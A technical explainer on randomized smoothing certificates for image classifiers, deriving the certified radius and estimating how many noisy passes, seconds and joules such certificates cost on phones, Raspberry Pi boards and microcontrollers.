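# The computational cost of randomized smoothing certification on phones and embedded hardware

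## What a smoothing certificate is and why a device would need one

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. To classify a photograph, the method runs a neural network on many copies of it, each with different random noise added, and returns the class the network chooses most often. The share of runs that chose that class determines a distance, and no change to the photograph smaller than that distance can change the answer. The method works with any classifier, including networks too large for most other kinds of proof. One certified answer usually takes between a few hundred and 100,000 runs of the network, which is tolerable on a server but much harder on a phone or a battery-powered sensor.

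The proof addresses a weakness that researchers have known about since around 2013. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who has the network's weights can find one efficiently. The attacker uses the weights to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error grows as each pixel changes, and then shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the error fastest. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that most defences that looked good in experiments later failed against stronger attacks. A certificate rules out every adversarial perturbation below a stated size, whatever method the attacker uses.

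### Why to treat a model on a device as public

A company that puts a network inside an app gives a copy of the network to everyone who installs the app. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone, of which 41% stored their models without encryption. Encryption gave limited protection because the phone has to decrypt a model before running it. The team used deliberately simple tools to read the memory of running apps and recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they tested. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes a later study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps.

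Models that ship with the operating system are exposed too. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's systems and found learned parameters in plain form in 368 of them. A stricter test would drop 43 of the 281 raw weight files behind that finding. An attacker can also often get physical access to devices that use microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors and wearables. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these chips lack the resources for many of the protections that larger machines use.

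An attacker who has a model's file may still be unable to attack it directly, because TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for running models on phones, supports only forward runs and gives no gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection this offers. They built a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 such models from Google Play apps back into a form with gradients; existing converters had managed 16. Earlier attacks, which computed perturbations on a similar public model and applied them to the app's model, succeeded 10.23% of the time. Attacks on the recovered models succeeded 89.03% of the time, with perturbations a hundredth of the size.

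An attacker still has to get the perturbed input onto somebody else's device. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, consider this the hard part because anyone can extract a model from their own installation, but users normally control what their own phone's camera or microphone takes in. The threat is therefore most serious where outsiders supply the input, such as a text message that reaches a spam filter or a road sign in front of a camera.

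Research on protecting these devices has mostly focused on keeping the weights secret. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial perturbations, but none of the defence papers did. The real gap is probably narrower, because their search terms did not include "robustness" or "certification". Hiding the weights is a weak defence because attackers have repeatedly found them, so a defence that works even when the weights are public is appealing.

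### From a vote to a radius

The *base classifier* is the ordinary network that runs on each noisy copy, and one such run is a *noisy pass*. To make a noisy copy, each input value receives an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the *noise level*. The *smoothed classifier* returns the class that the base classifier returns most often under this noise. The probability that a noisy pass returns that class is the *top-class probability*, p_A. Earlier work had derived a guarantee from p_A, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest one possible.

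The noisy copies of an input x form a round cloud centred on x. If an attacker moves x by a perturbation of length d, the noisy copies of the perturbed input form an identical cloud, shifted by d. When d is small, the clouds overlap heavily, so if the classifier predicts a class for a large majority of the copies in the first cloud, it must still predict that class for many of the copies in the second.

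The only known fact about the base classifier is that class A fills a share p_A of the first cloud, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which class A fills as little of the second cloud as possible. In this arrangement, class A consists of the points with the lowest ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's, up to a share p_A of the first cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement is worse. The ratio rises along the direction of the attack and stays constant in every direction at right angles to it, so the boundary is flat and at right angles to the attack, with class A on the near side.

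Now only position along the attack direction matters. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of that function. In the first cloud, the boundary that leaves a share p_A behind it lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The second cloud's centre is d closer to the boundary, so there class A keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

Class A still wins if this is more than one half, which happens exactly when the expression inside the outer brackets is positive. That means d < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the *certified radius* is

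R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If p_A = 0.9, the radius is about 1.28σ, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 would then leave class A with at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, of the vote.

The derivation holds even if the attacker knows the network's weights. It also assumes nothing about the network's design, so it applies to a small quantized network as well as a large one. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. A method that guarantees a larger radius therefore has to use information about the network beyond its vote shares.

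The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, with input values scaled to run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, an image has 3,072 values. A radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one value by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3 steps out of 255. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of about 28 at σ = 0.5, and a network not trained on such noisy images will often misclassify them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of the same level added. The theorem does not require this, but without it p_A tends to be too low to certify much. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p_A but also makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls.

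### Estimating the vote by sampling

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, because that would require knowing the network's output throughout a space of thousands of dimensions. The device can only estimate it by running the base classifier on randomly noised copies of the input and counting how often it returns class A. If it returns class A in 90 of 100 passes, p_A may be 0.9, or it may be 0.8 and class A came up more often than expected by chance. The certificate therefore needs a value that p_A is very unlikely to fall below.

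The Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound on p_A from k wins in n passes. It starts with a candidate value near zero and raises it until the probability of seeing k or more wins reaches α, the *failure probability*. That candidate is the lower bound, and it exceeds the true p_A at most a fraction α of the time. With α = 0.001, 90 wins in 100 give a lower bound of about 0.775, which certifies a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5. With 90,000 wins in 100,000, the bound rises to about 0.897 and the radius to 0.63, close to the 0.64 that could be certified if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. The extra passes provide stronger evidence of the network's robustness without changing it.

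There is a statistical trap here, since the class in the lead after a round of voting may owe its lead partly to luck, while the bound assumes that someone fixed the class before counting. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem with two separate samples:

1. Run 100 noisy passes and note the most frequent class.
2. Run 100,000 new noisy passes and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound from the second count alone.
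4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, which means declining to answer.

If step 1 picks a class that is not the true majority, that class will almost always fail the test in step 4, and the procedure will return no certificate rather than a false one. A certification procedure is *sound* if its certificates are false no more often than the stated failure probability, and this one is sound for any number of passes. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on a desktop graphics card.

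Two measures summarise performance over a test set. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of inputs that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies at that radius or more. *Average certified radius* is the mean radius over all inputs, counting wrong answers and abstentions as zero. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the same smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of unperturbed images. Their best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 37%, with σ = 0.5, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 57%.

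### What the guarantee assumes and what it leaves open

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) assume that the attacker may know the architecture, the weights and the clean input, but does not control the computation and cannot know the noise, which the device draws afresh for every query. If an app used a fixed random seed instead, an attacker who had unpacked the app could generate the same noise and search for a perturbation that fools the network on those particular noisy copies. The sampled vote would then no longer be a reliable estimate of p_A.

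The noise also has to follow the right distribution. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson altered one bit in every 64 inside a random number generator, which made the certification procedure misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency.

The proof also assumes that the base classifier's output does not depend on its earlier calls and that arithmetic is exact, as Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. They built a contrived classifier that exploits rounding errors, and the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point with an adversarial example only 0.8 away. Correcting the arithmetic made little difference for the ordinary image classifiers they tested.

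A smoothing certificate still holds if an attacker reads the network's weights, but it does not cover a network whose weights the attacker has changed. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in one of Apple's weight files and flipped the model's answer on 7 of 8 test inputs. An attacker with that much control could also replace the vote's result directly.

Even a certificate that meets all these conditions only bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, and the class itself may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness may currently amount to "security theater". Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one class with probability 0.75 everywhere. It is useless, but it receives a certificate on every input. An input that an attacker has already perturbed can likewise receive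 a certificate for the wrong class.

Whether this objection is fatal depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can make. If the perturbation is shorter than the radius certified around the *received* input, the clean original also lies within that radius, and the smoothed classifier gives both the same class. Zargarbashi and colleagues rely on this symmetry, and Cullen and colleagues accept it. In that case, the certificate shows that tampering did not change the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. It gives no such assurance if the attacker can exceed the radius. For example, attack benchmarks commonly use a change of 8 steps out of 255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, which has length 1.74 and lies well outside a radius of 0.5.

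Other manipulations do not fit a Euclidean radius. A slight rotation can change many pixel values by a large amount. Agyemang and colleagues flipped the decision of one of Apple's text-message filters in 13 of 20 trials by inserting invisible zero-width spaces, and no pixel-style distance describes an inserted character. The guarantee also does not cover backdoors planted during training, theft of the model, or denial of service. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation just inside the radius can push the vote so close to a tie that the sampling procedure abstains, even though the smoothed classifier's true answer is unchanged.

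Cullen and colleagues add that certified radii can guide an attacker's search, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. That advice achieves little on a device, since anyone who has extracted the weights can run the vote and compute the radii themselves.

### Three classes of device

These devices differ in memory by a factor of thousands. The memory sizes and clock speeds below are for models that Huckelberry and colleagues list as typical.

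| Class | Example | Working memory | Clock speed | Arithmetic | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Samsung Galaxy S24 | 8 GB | 3.2 GHz | Processor, graphics unit and a neural accelerator that favours low-precision numbers | Battery, with little room to shed heat |
| Single-board computer | Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 GB | 2.4 GHz | General-purpose processor, floating point and integer | A few watts, usually from a mains adapter |
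| Microcontroller | Three development boards | 340 KB to 1 MB | 120 to 216 MHz | Mostly integer, with limited floating point | Milliwatts, often from a small battery |

Smoothing needs hardly more memory than a single run of the network, because the passes can run one after another. Cullen and colleagues observe that the passes can also run in parallel on as many graphics cards as the operator owns. But a phone has only one graphics unit and a microcontroller has none, so on these devices the extra passes take more time and energy. A microcontroller must also have room to store the network before it can run any passes. A million weights stored as 32-bit numbers take 4 MB, more than the 1 to 2 MB of permanent storage on the boards in the table. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers reduces this to 1 MB.

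For example, a Raspberry Pi 4, the predecessor of the board in the table, might classify CIFAR-10 images with SqueezeNet, a convolutional network designed to have few weights. The noise level σ is 0.5, the target radius is 0.5 and the failure probability is 0.001. Since the target radius equals σ, the formula requires Φ⁻¹(p_A) to be at least 1, so p_A must be at least Φ(1), or about 0.841. The Pi therefore has to run enough noisy passes to show, with at most one chance in a thousand of being wrong, that SqueezeNet returns the same class on at least 84.1% of all possible noisy copies of the image.

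## Deciding which guarantee is needed and counting the noisy passes

The usual figure of 100,000 noisy passes comes from research evaluations that measure the largest radius the method can prove for each test image. A device rarely needs that measurement. It may need only the smoothed classifier's answer, which takes a vote of at least 11 passes at a failure probability of 0.001. Or it may need to confirm that the answer is safe against perturbations up to a size its designer chose in advance. At the same failure probability, confirming a radius equal to the noise level takes at least 40 passes. Measuring the largest provable radius has no natural stopping point, because more passes can always raise it a little.

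### Why certifying on a server does not spare the device the vote

A developer can certify a test set once, before release, on server hardware, though this is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a desktop graphics card, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. The result is the certified accuracy at each radius for the test set as a whole.

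That statistic describes the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply to a device that runs the base classifier once per input. The theorem limits how far the share of votes can move when the input moves, and it does not protect a single run. If the device runs once on the clean image, an attacker with the weights can try to fool it as they would any other neural network. If it runs once on a noisy copy, it gives the wrong class one time in ten when p_A is 0.9, even with no attacker present. The device therefore has to classify multiple noisy copies of each input and take a vote.

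A device can make a prediction without computing the radius. Cohen and colleagues published separate procedures for prediction and certification, and later work keeps them separate. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use one smoothed network to choose a noise level for each image and another to classify it. In normal use, both networks only predict by majority vote, and the paper counts each smoothed prediction as 100 passes.

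Suppose the server found that 45% of test images were correct and certified at radius 0.5. On a device that only votes, the smoothed classifier should then be right on about 45% of similar inputs under any perturbation smaller than 0.5, but the device can't identify which inputs those are. That may be enough for a photo-sorting app. A face-recognition lock should probably reject any input for which it cannot prove the required radius, so it has to check that radius on the device for each input. It is harder to think of a device that needs the largest provable radius for each input.

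### Returning the vote

The prediction procedure runs n noisy passes and compares the vote counts of the two most frequent classes. If those classes were equally likely, their votes would split like tosses of a fair coin. The device returns the leading class if the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be at most α. Otherwise it abstains. Cohen and colleagues prove that this procedure returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer with probability at most α.

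If each pass were a fair coin flip, all n passes would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The factor of 2 is there because the device picks the leading class only after seeing the votes. Ten unanimous passes give 0.00195, which is too high for α = 0.001, but eleven give 0.00098, which is low enough.

Eleven passes are enough only if they all agree. With more passes, the leading class can win without every vote. If all the votes go to two classes, it needs 67 out of 100, 553 out of 1,000, or about 51.7% of 10,000. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 passes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The 100-pass vote took 0.15 seconds and was correct on 65% of images.

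Those abstention rates are for unperturbed images. As the previous section noted, an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie and make the device abstain. To return an answer at least 99% of the time, a 100-pass vote needs a true share of about 77% for the leading class. By the formula behind the certified radius, the share stays above 77% as long as the perturbation is shorter than that radius minus 0.73σ. With 1,000 passes the deduction shrinks to 0.22σ, and with 10,000 to 0.07σ. At σ = 0.5, an input with p_A = 0.99 has a true radius of 1.16, but a 100-pass vote is guaranteed to maintain the 99% answer rate only for perturbations up to about 0.80. A designer who cares about availability as well as correctness should account for this smaller radius when choosing the number of passes.

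### Confirming a radius fixed in advance

To confirm a radius r, the device has to show that p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). If all n passes return the same class, the Clopper–Pearson bound takes a simple form. It is the value of p for which n wins in a row would have probability exactly α, so pⁿ = α and the bound is α^(1/n). The device therefore needs

α^(1/n) ≥ Φ(r/σ), or equivalently n ≥ ln α / ln Φ(r/σ).

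For r = σ and α = 0.001, this is 6.908 / 0.1728 = 39.99, which rounds up to 40 passes. The count rises steeply as the radius grows relative to the noise.

| Radius to confirm | p_A must be at least | Fewest passes, all unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 69.1% | 19 |
| 1σ | 84.1% | 40 |
| 1.5σ | 93.3% | 100 |
| 2σ | 97.7% | 301 |
| 2.5σ | 99.4% | 1,109 |
| 3σ | 99.87% | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 99.997% | about 218,000 |

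Since only the ratio r/σ matters, adding more noise reduces the number of passes needed to confirm a given radius. A radius of 0.5 takes at least 301 passes at σ = 0.25, 40 at σ = 0.5 and 19 at σ = 1. However, more noise also lowers accuracy. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with Gaussian noise at each of these levels. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.0%, 45.7% and 36.5% respectively, and accuracy on unperturbed images was 81.3%, 68.7% and 51.5%. The middle setting looks like a reasonable compromise for a slow device, although it gives up more than 12 points of ordinary accuracy. Choosing the noise for each image separately, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* does, reduces the trade-off but adds about 60% to the computation needed for inference.

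The counts in the table are minimums. An input with p_A = 0.99 qualifies comfortably for a radius of σ, yet its top class wins all 40 passes only 67% of the time. A device that allows one miss needs 54 passes, and one that allows two needs 67. The device must fix the number of passes beforehand, because adding passes until the count looks good would invalidate α. Other tests allow a device to stop early. For example, *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) confirms a chosen radius in stages.

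The device also has to choose which class to test. The standard procedure uses 100 passes for this before it starts counting, which would more than triple the computation in a 40-pass test. A single run on the clean image is enough for soundness, which only requires choosing the class without using the passes that the device will count.

Alternatively, the device can use the same passes to choose the class and count its votes if it halves α. Reusing the passes adds one new way to fail, because a class without a true majority can win by luck, and this at most doubles the failure probability. With α = 0.0005 in the formula, the minimum number of passes for a radius of σ rises from 40 to 44.

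Lowering the failure probability α takes relatively few extra passes, because the number of unanimous passes needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the minimum, from 40 to 80. The lower value matters for a device that runs all day. A camera that certifies one frame per second issues up to 86,400 certificates a day, and with α = 0.001, an average of 86 of them could be false in the worst case. At one in a million, the worst case is an average of about one false certificate every twelve days.

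### Measuring the largest provable radius

The same formula caps the radius that n passes can certify at σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is therefore unlimited. For less certain inputs, the loss in certified radius depends on p_A. The table gives the radius that the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies at α = 0.001 when the observed share of wins equals p_A, and the percentage lost compared with knowing p_A.

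| p_A | True radius | 100 passes | 1,000 passes | 10,000 passes | 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.52σ | 0.11σ (−79%) | 0.39σ (−25%) | 0.48σ (−8%) | 0.51σ (−2%) |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 0.76σ (−41%) | 1.11σ (−13%) | 1.23σ (−4%) | 1.26σ (−1%) |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.35σ (−42%) | 1.98σ (−15%) | 2.21σ (−5%) | 2.29σ (−2%) |
| 1 | unlimited | 1.50σ | 2.46σ | 3.20σ | 3.81σ |

In absolute terms, a small sample reduces the certified radius most for the easiest inputs. Going from 100,000 passes to 100 shrinks the radius by 0.40σ for an input with p_A = 0.7, by 0.94σ for one with p_A = 0.99, and by 2.31σ for one that the network classifies the same way on every pass. This happens because Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1. Lowering the bound on p_A by a tenth of a percentage point shrinks the radius by about 0.006σ around 0.9 and by nearly 0.04σ around 0.99. With 100 passes, the bound cannot exceed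 0.933, however robust the input is.

The hard input in the first row, however, loses four fifths of its small radius. With 100 passes, an input gets no certificate if fewer than 66 of them return the top class.

### Using 100 times fewer passes

The table suggests that most of the 100,000 passes add very little. Emmanouil Seferis and several co-authors have argued this in three papers. In *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*, Seferis, Kollias and Burton (2023) found that the reduction in average certified radius was "not too large", even when the number of passes was cut a hundredfold or more.

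Seferis, Kollias and Cheng ran a fuller version in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024). Using networks released by Cohen and colleagues, they certified every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet image at α = 0.001, and varied only the number of passes. These are the average certified radii at σ = 0.5, each also given as a share of the 10,000-pass result.

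| Passes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.119 (24%) | 0.148 (20%) |
| 100 | 0.276 (55%) | 0.326 (44%) |
| 250 | 0.354 (71%) | 0.414 (56%) |
| 1,000 | 0.430 (86%) | 0.602 (82%) |
| 10,000 | 0.501 | 0.734 |

They also derived a rule of thumb to explain the pattern. With n passes, the lower bound on p_A falls short of the true value by about z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), where z is about 3.29 at α = 0.001. They put this shortfall into the radius formula, replaced Φ⁻¹ with a simple algebraic approximation, and found that the relative loss of radius is roughly the same for all p_A above 0.8. The share of the average radius that survives is then about

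1 − 1.64z/√n.

This gives 46% for 100 passes, 83% for 1,000, 95% for 10,000 and 98% for 100,000. The noise level cancels out, which agrees with their measurements on CIFAR-10, where relative losses were similar across noise levels.

According to the paper's abstract, using one or two orders of magnitude fewer passes commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. This is about right for a cut from 100,000 to 1,000 passes, where the rule predicts a loss of about 16%. But a cut from 10,000 to 100 removes roughly half the radius, so the effect of using 100 times fewer passes depends on the starting number. The rule also overestimates how much of the radius remains for very easy inputs. By the exact bound, an input with p_A = 0.999 that misses once in 1,000 passes keeps 76% of its true radius, while the rule predicts 83%.

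The paper's algorithm also has a small statistical flaw. It uses the same sample to choose the class and to count how often that class is predicted, without halving α, so its failure probability could be as high as 0.002. Correcting this would barely change the radii.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended the approach to models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. A vote over raw text would be useless because two answers with the same meaning but different wording would count as different classes. They add a second model, which they call an oracle, to sort the answers into groups. It can label each answer as harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's fixed commands, or decide whether it means the same as an earlier answer. They add noise only to the image, not to the prompt.

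The paper corrects for the oracle's mistakes. Suppose answers fall into two groups and the oracle mislabels a share ε of them, with ε below one half. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the oracle reports a share q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. Solving for p gives (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is at least q when q is above one half. The authors conclude that one can ignore the mistakes and use q as a lower bound on p.

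That conclusion depends on the errors being equally common in both directions. If an oracle instead labels 30% of harmful answers as harmless and never labels a harmless answer as harmful, a true share of 50% harmless would look like 65%, and the radius would be too large. An oracle could plausibly miss harmful content more often than it raises false alarms, so anyone using this method should measure the two error rates separately.

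The team tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, on images that accompanied harmful requests, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. On average, 100 passes gave about half the radius of 10,000 passes and about 60% of the radius of 1,000, in line with the earlier results on classifiers. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 15% compared with 10,000 passes. On four A100 server graphics cards, up to about 50 passes took 1.6 seconds, nearly the same as a single answer, because the cards ran the passes in parallel. A hundred passes took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. On a phone or a Raspberry Pi, 50 passes would take noticeably longer than one.

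### What the average radius hides

All three papers measure the loss by the average certified radius, and Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using that measure. Their simplest counterexample is a classifier that always returns the same class. On a data set with two equally common classes, it is right half the time, and its radius on those inputs grows without limit as passes are added. They compare this constant classifier with a useful one that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the constant classifier has the larger average radius with 50 passes (0.565 against 0.544), the useful one has the larger radius with 100 (0.756 against 0.750), and the constant one does again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and with any larger number.

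The cause is the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near 1, which is also why small samples greatly reduce the certified radius of easy inputs. With 100,000 passes, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts an input's radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. That adds as much to the average as taking a misclassified input from p_A = 0 to 0.76. Training methods have come to favor easy inputs as a result. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, plain training with Gaussian noise gave an average radius of 0.562 and was correct on 68.7% of unperturbed images. Sun, Mao and colleagues built a method that deliberately discards hard images during training. It reached an average radius of 0.760, slightly above the best published method they tested, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 59.3%.

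A device that makes few passes would lose much of this gain. With 100 passes, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only about 0.12σ to the expected radius, because both values already give a radius close to the largest that 100 passes can certify. A model that ranks first in a paper at 100,000 passes may therefore not rank first on the device. A device that only needs to confirm a radius of 0.5 also gains nothing from proving 1.5, so halving the average radius can matter less than it sounds. Much of the lost radius is what easy inputs had beyond the target.

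Sun, Mao and colleagues suggest reporting certified accuracy at fixed radii. If the number of passes may vary, they suggest reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with many passes. The distribution is more useful for a device because a developer can measure it once on a server and then work out how many inputs any smaller number of passes would certify.

### Settings for the running example

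The SqueezeNet example follows an experiment in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, in which Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary smoothing on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 100,000 passes per image and α = 0.001. They trained their on-device networks without noise to suit their proposed method, but ordinary smoothing hardly works on such networks. In their tests of a larger network, ResNet-110, at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 0.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 without noise in training and 41.4% with it. The example therefore assumes a SqueezeNet trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, which makes training harder but adds no computation to a pass.

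For each number of passes, the table lists how many wins the Pi needs to show that p_A is at least 84.1%, and the chance that an input with a given p_A gets that many. The last column estimates the share of CIFAR-10 images that would be correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. This estimate combines the required wins with the certified accuracies that Sun, Mao and colleagues published for plain noise training, interpolated between radii. A SqueezeNet may well do worse than the network they tested, so the differences between rows are more informative than the estimated shares themselves.

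| Passes counted | Wins needed | Success if p_A = 0.90 | Success if p_A = 0.95 | Success if p_A = 0.99 | Estimated certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1% | 13% | 67% | 22% |
| 100 | 95 | 6% | 62% | over 99% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 877 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 42% |
| 10,000 | about 85.3% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 45% |
| 100,000 | about 84.5% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 46% |

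A thousand passes seem like the sensible default for a fixed budget. They require a hundredth of the computation of the standard evaluation and lower certified accuracy by around 4 percentage points, with the entire loss coming from inputs whose true radius is just above the target. Cutting to 100 passes lowers certified accuracy by about another 10 points.

Better training can recover much of that loss. In the comparison by Sun, Mao and colleagues, the best published method, which treats easy and hard images differently, certified 44.6% of images at radius 0.75, against 34.0% for plain noise training. An input needs a radius of about 0.75 for an even chance of passing the 100-pass test. By the same interpolation, the better-trained network would certify about 44% of images at radius 0.5 with 100 passes, slightly more than the plainly trained network certifies with 1,000. But it would classify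 62.3% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 68.7% for the plainly trained network.

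## Converting passes into seconds and battery charge

On a Raspberry Pi 4, a certificate that uses 1,000 noisy passes of SqueezeNet takes about 7 seconds, and one that uses the standard 100,000 takes more than 11 minutes. Nearly all of this time goes on running the network. Counting the votes is trivial, and a device that confirms a fixed radius does not even need to compute a confidence bound, because its designer can store the required number of wins in advance. The time for one certificate is therefore roughly

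T = n × (t_net + t_noise) / b,

where n is the number of passes, t_net is the time to run the base classifier on one noisy copy by itself, and t_noise is the time to generate the noise for that copy. The last term, b, is the gain from batching, which means running several copies through the network together. If a batch of 50 copies takes as long as 5 single runs, b is 10.

The energy is

E = n × e,

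where e is the energy per pass. When nobody has measured e directly, the average power multiplied by the time per pass gives an estimate. A device that draws 6 watts and spends 7 milliseconds on each pass uses about 0.042 joules per pass.

### Measured times on two small boards

Lin and colleagues timed ordinary smoothing on a Raspberry Pi 4 and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with its own graphics unit, as a baseline for a method that avoids sampling. The table also includes two server-class results, their own on an A100 and the 2019 result of Cohen and colleagues on an RTX 2080 Ti. Each of the six certificates is for a CIFAR-10 image and uses 100,000 passes.

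| Hardware | Network | Time per image | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | ResNet-110 | 15 s | 0.15 ms |
| A100 | ResNet-110 | 9.8 s | 0.10 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 0.92 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 0.33 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 6.9 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 2.4 ms |

The last column is the measured time divided by 100,000, so it includes the time spent generating noise and any speedup from batching. The Jetson took about nine times as long as the A100 on the same network, and the Pi took about 21 times as long as the Jetson. At this rate, the Pi would need 80 days to certify the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

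The gap between the two networks on the Pi shows that a network with a small file can still be slow to run 1,000 times. SqueezeNet's small number of weights saves storage, but ShuffleNet's designers minimised arithmetic, which has more influence on the time per pass.

The Pi times could probably be reduced somewhat. Lin and colleagues ran the networks in PyTorch, a general research framework, using only the Pi's main processor. Software written specifically for small Arm processors may well be faster.

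Server times for larger images have hardly changed since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Lin and colleagues took 123.5 seconds on the newer A100 with ViT-B/16, a larger network than the earlier ResNet-50. Running bigger models has offset some of the speed gained from faster hardware.

Lin and colleagues did not measure energy, and nobody appears to have published measurements of the energy a smoothing certificate uses on a phone, single-board computer or microcontroller. The energy figures in this section are therefore estimates. Multiplying the measured time by the hardware's maximum rated power gives a rough upper limit. For 100,000 passes of ResNet-110, that limit is about 3,750 joules on the RTX 2080 Ti (250 watts), 3,900 on the A100 (400 watts) and 2,300 on the Jetson (25 watts in its highest power mode). The Jetson is far slower than the other two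 but probably uses no more energy per certificate.

### The running example in seconds and joules

The next table applies the Pi's 6.9 ms per pass to the SqueezeNet example. It assumes the Pi draws 6 watts, which is typical of a Pi 4 with all four cores busy. The last column repeats the previous section's estimates of certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

| Passes | Time | Energy | Estimated certified accuracy |
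|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.08 s | 0.5 J | none (vote only) |
| 40 | 0.28 s | 1.7 J | 22% |
| 100 | 0.69 s | 4.1 J | 32% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 s | 41 J | 42% |
| 10,000 | 69 s | 415 J | 45% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 min | 4,100 J | 46% |

Going from 1,000 passes to 10,000 adds a minute and certifies only about 3 more images per hundred. A common 37 watt-hour power bank could power about 3,200 certificates of 1,000 passes each, or 32 of 100,000 each, if it lost no energy in conversion.

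These times are based on the assumption that running time grows in proportion to the number of passes. Lin and colleagues published times only for 100,000 passes, which can't confirm this, but Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet times provide a partial check. Their 100,000-pass certificate took 1.1 ms per pass and their 100-pass vote took 1.5 ms, about a third more. Fixed overhead, such as starting the computation, takes up a larger share of a short run, and a handful of passes may not fill a batch.

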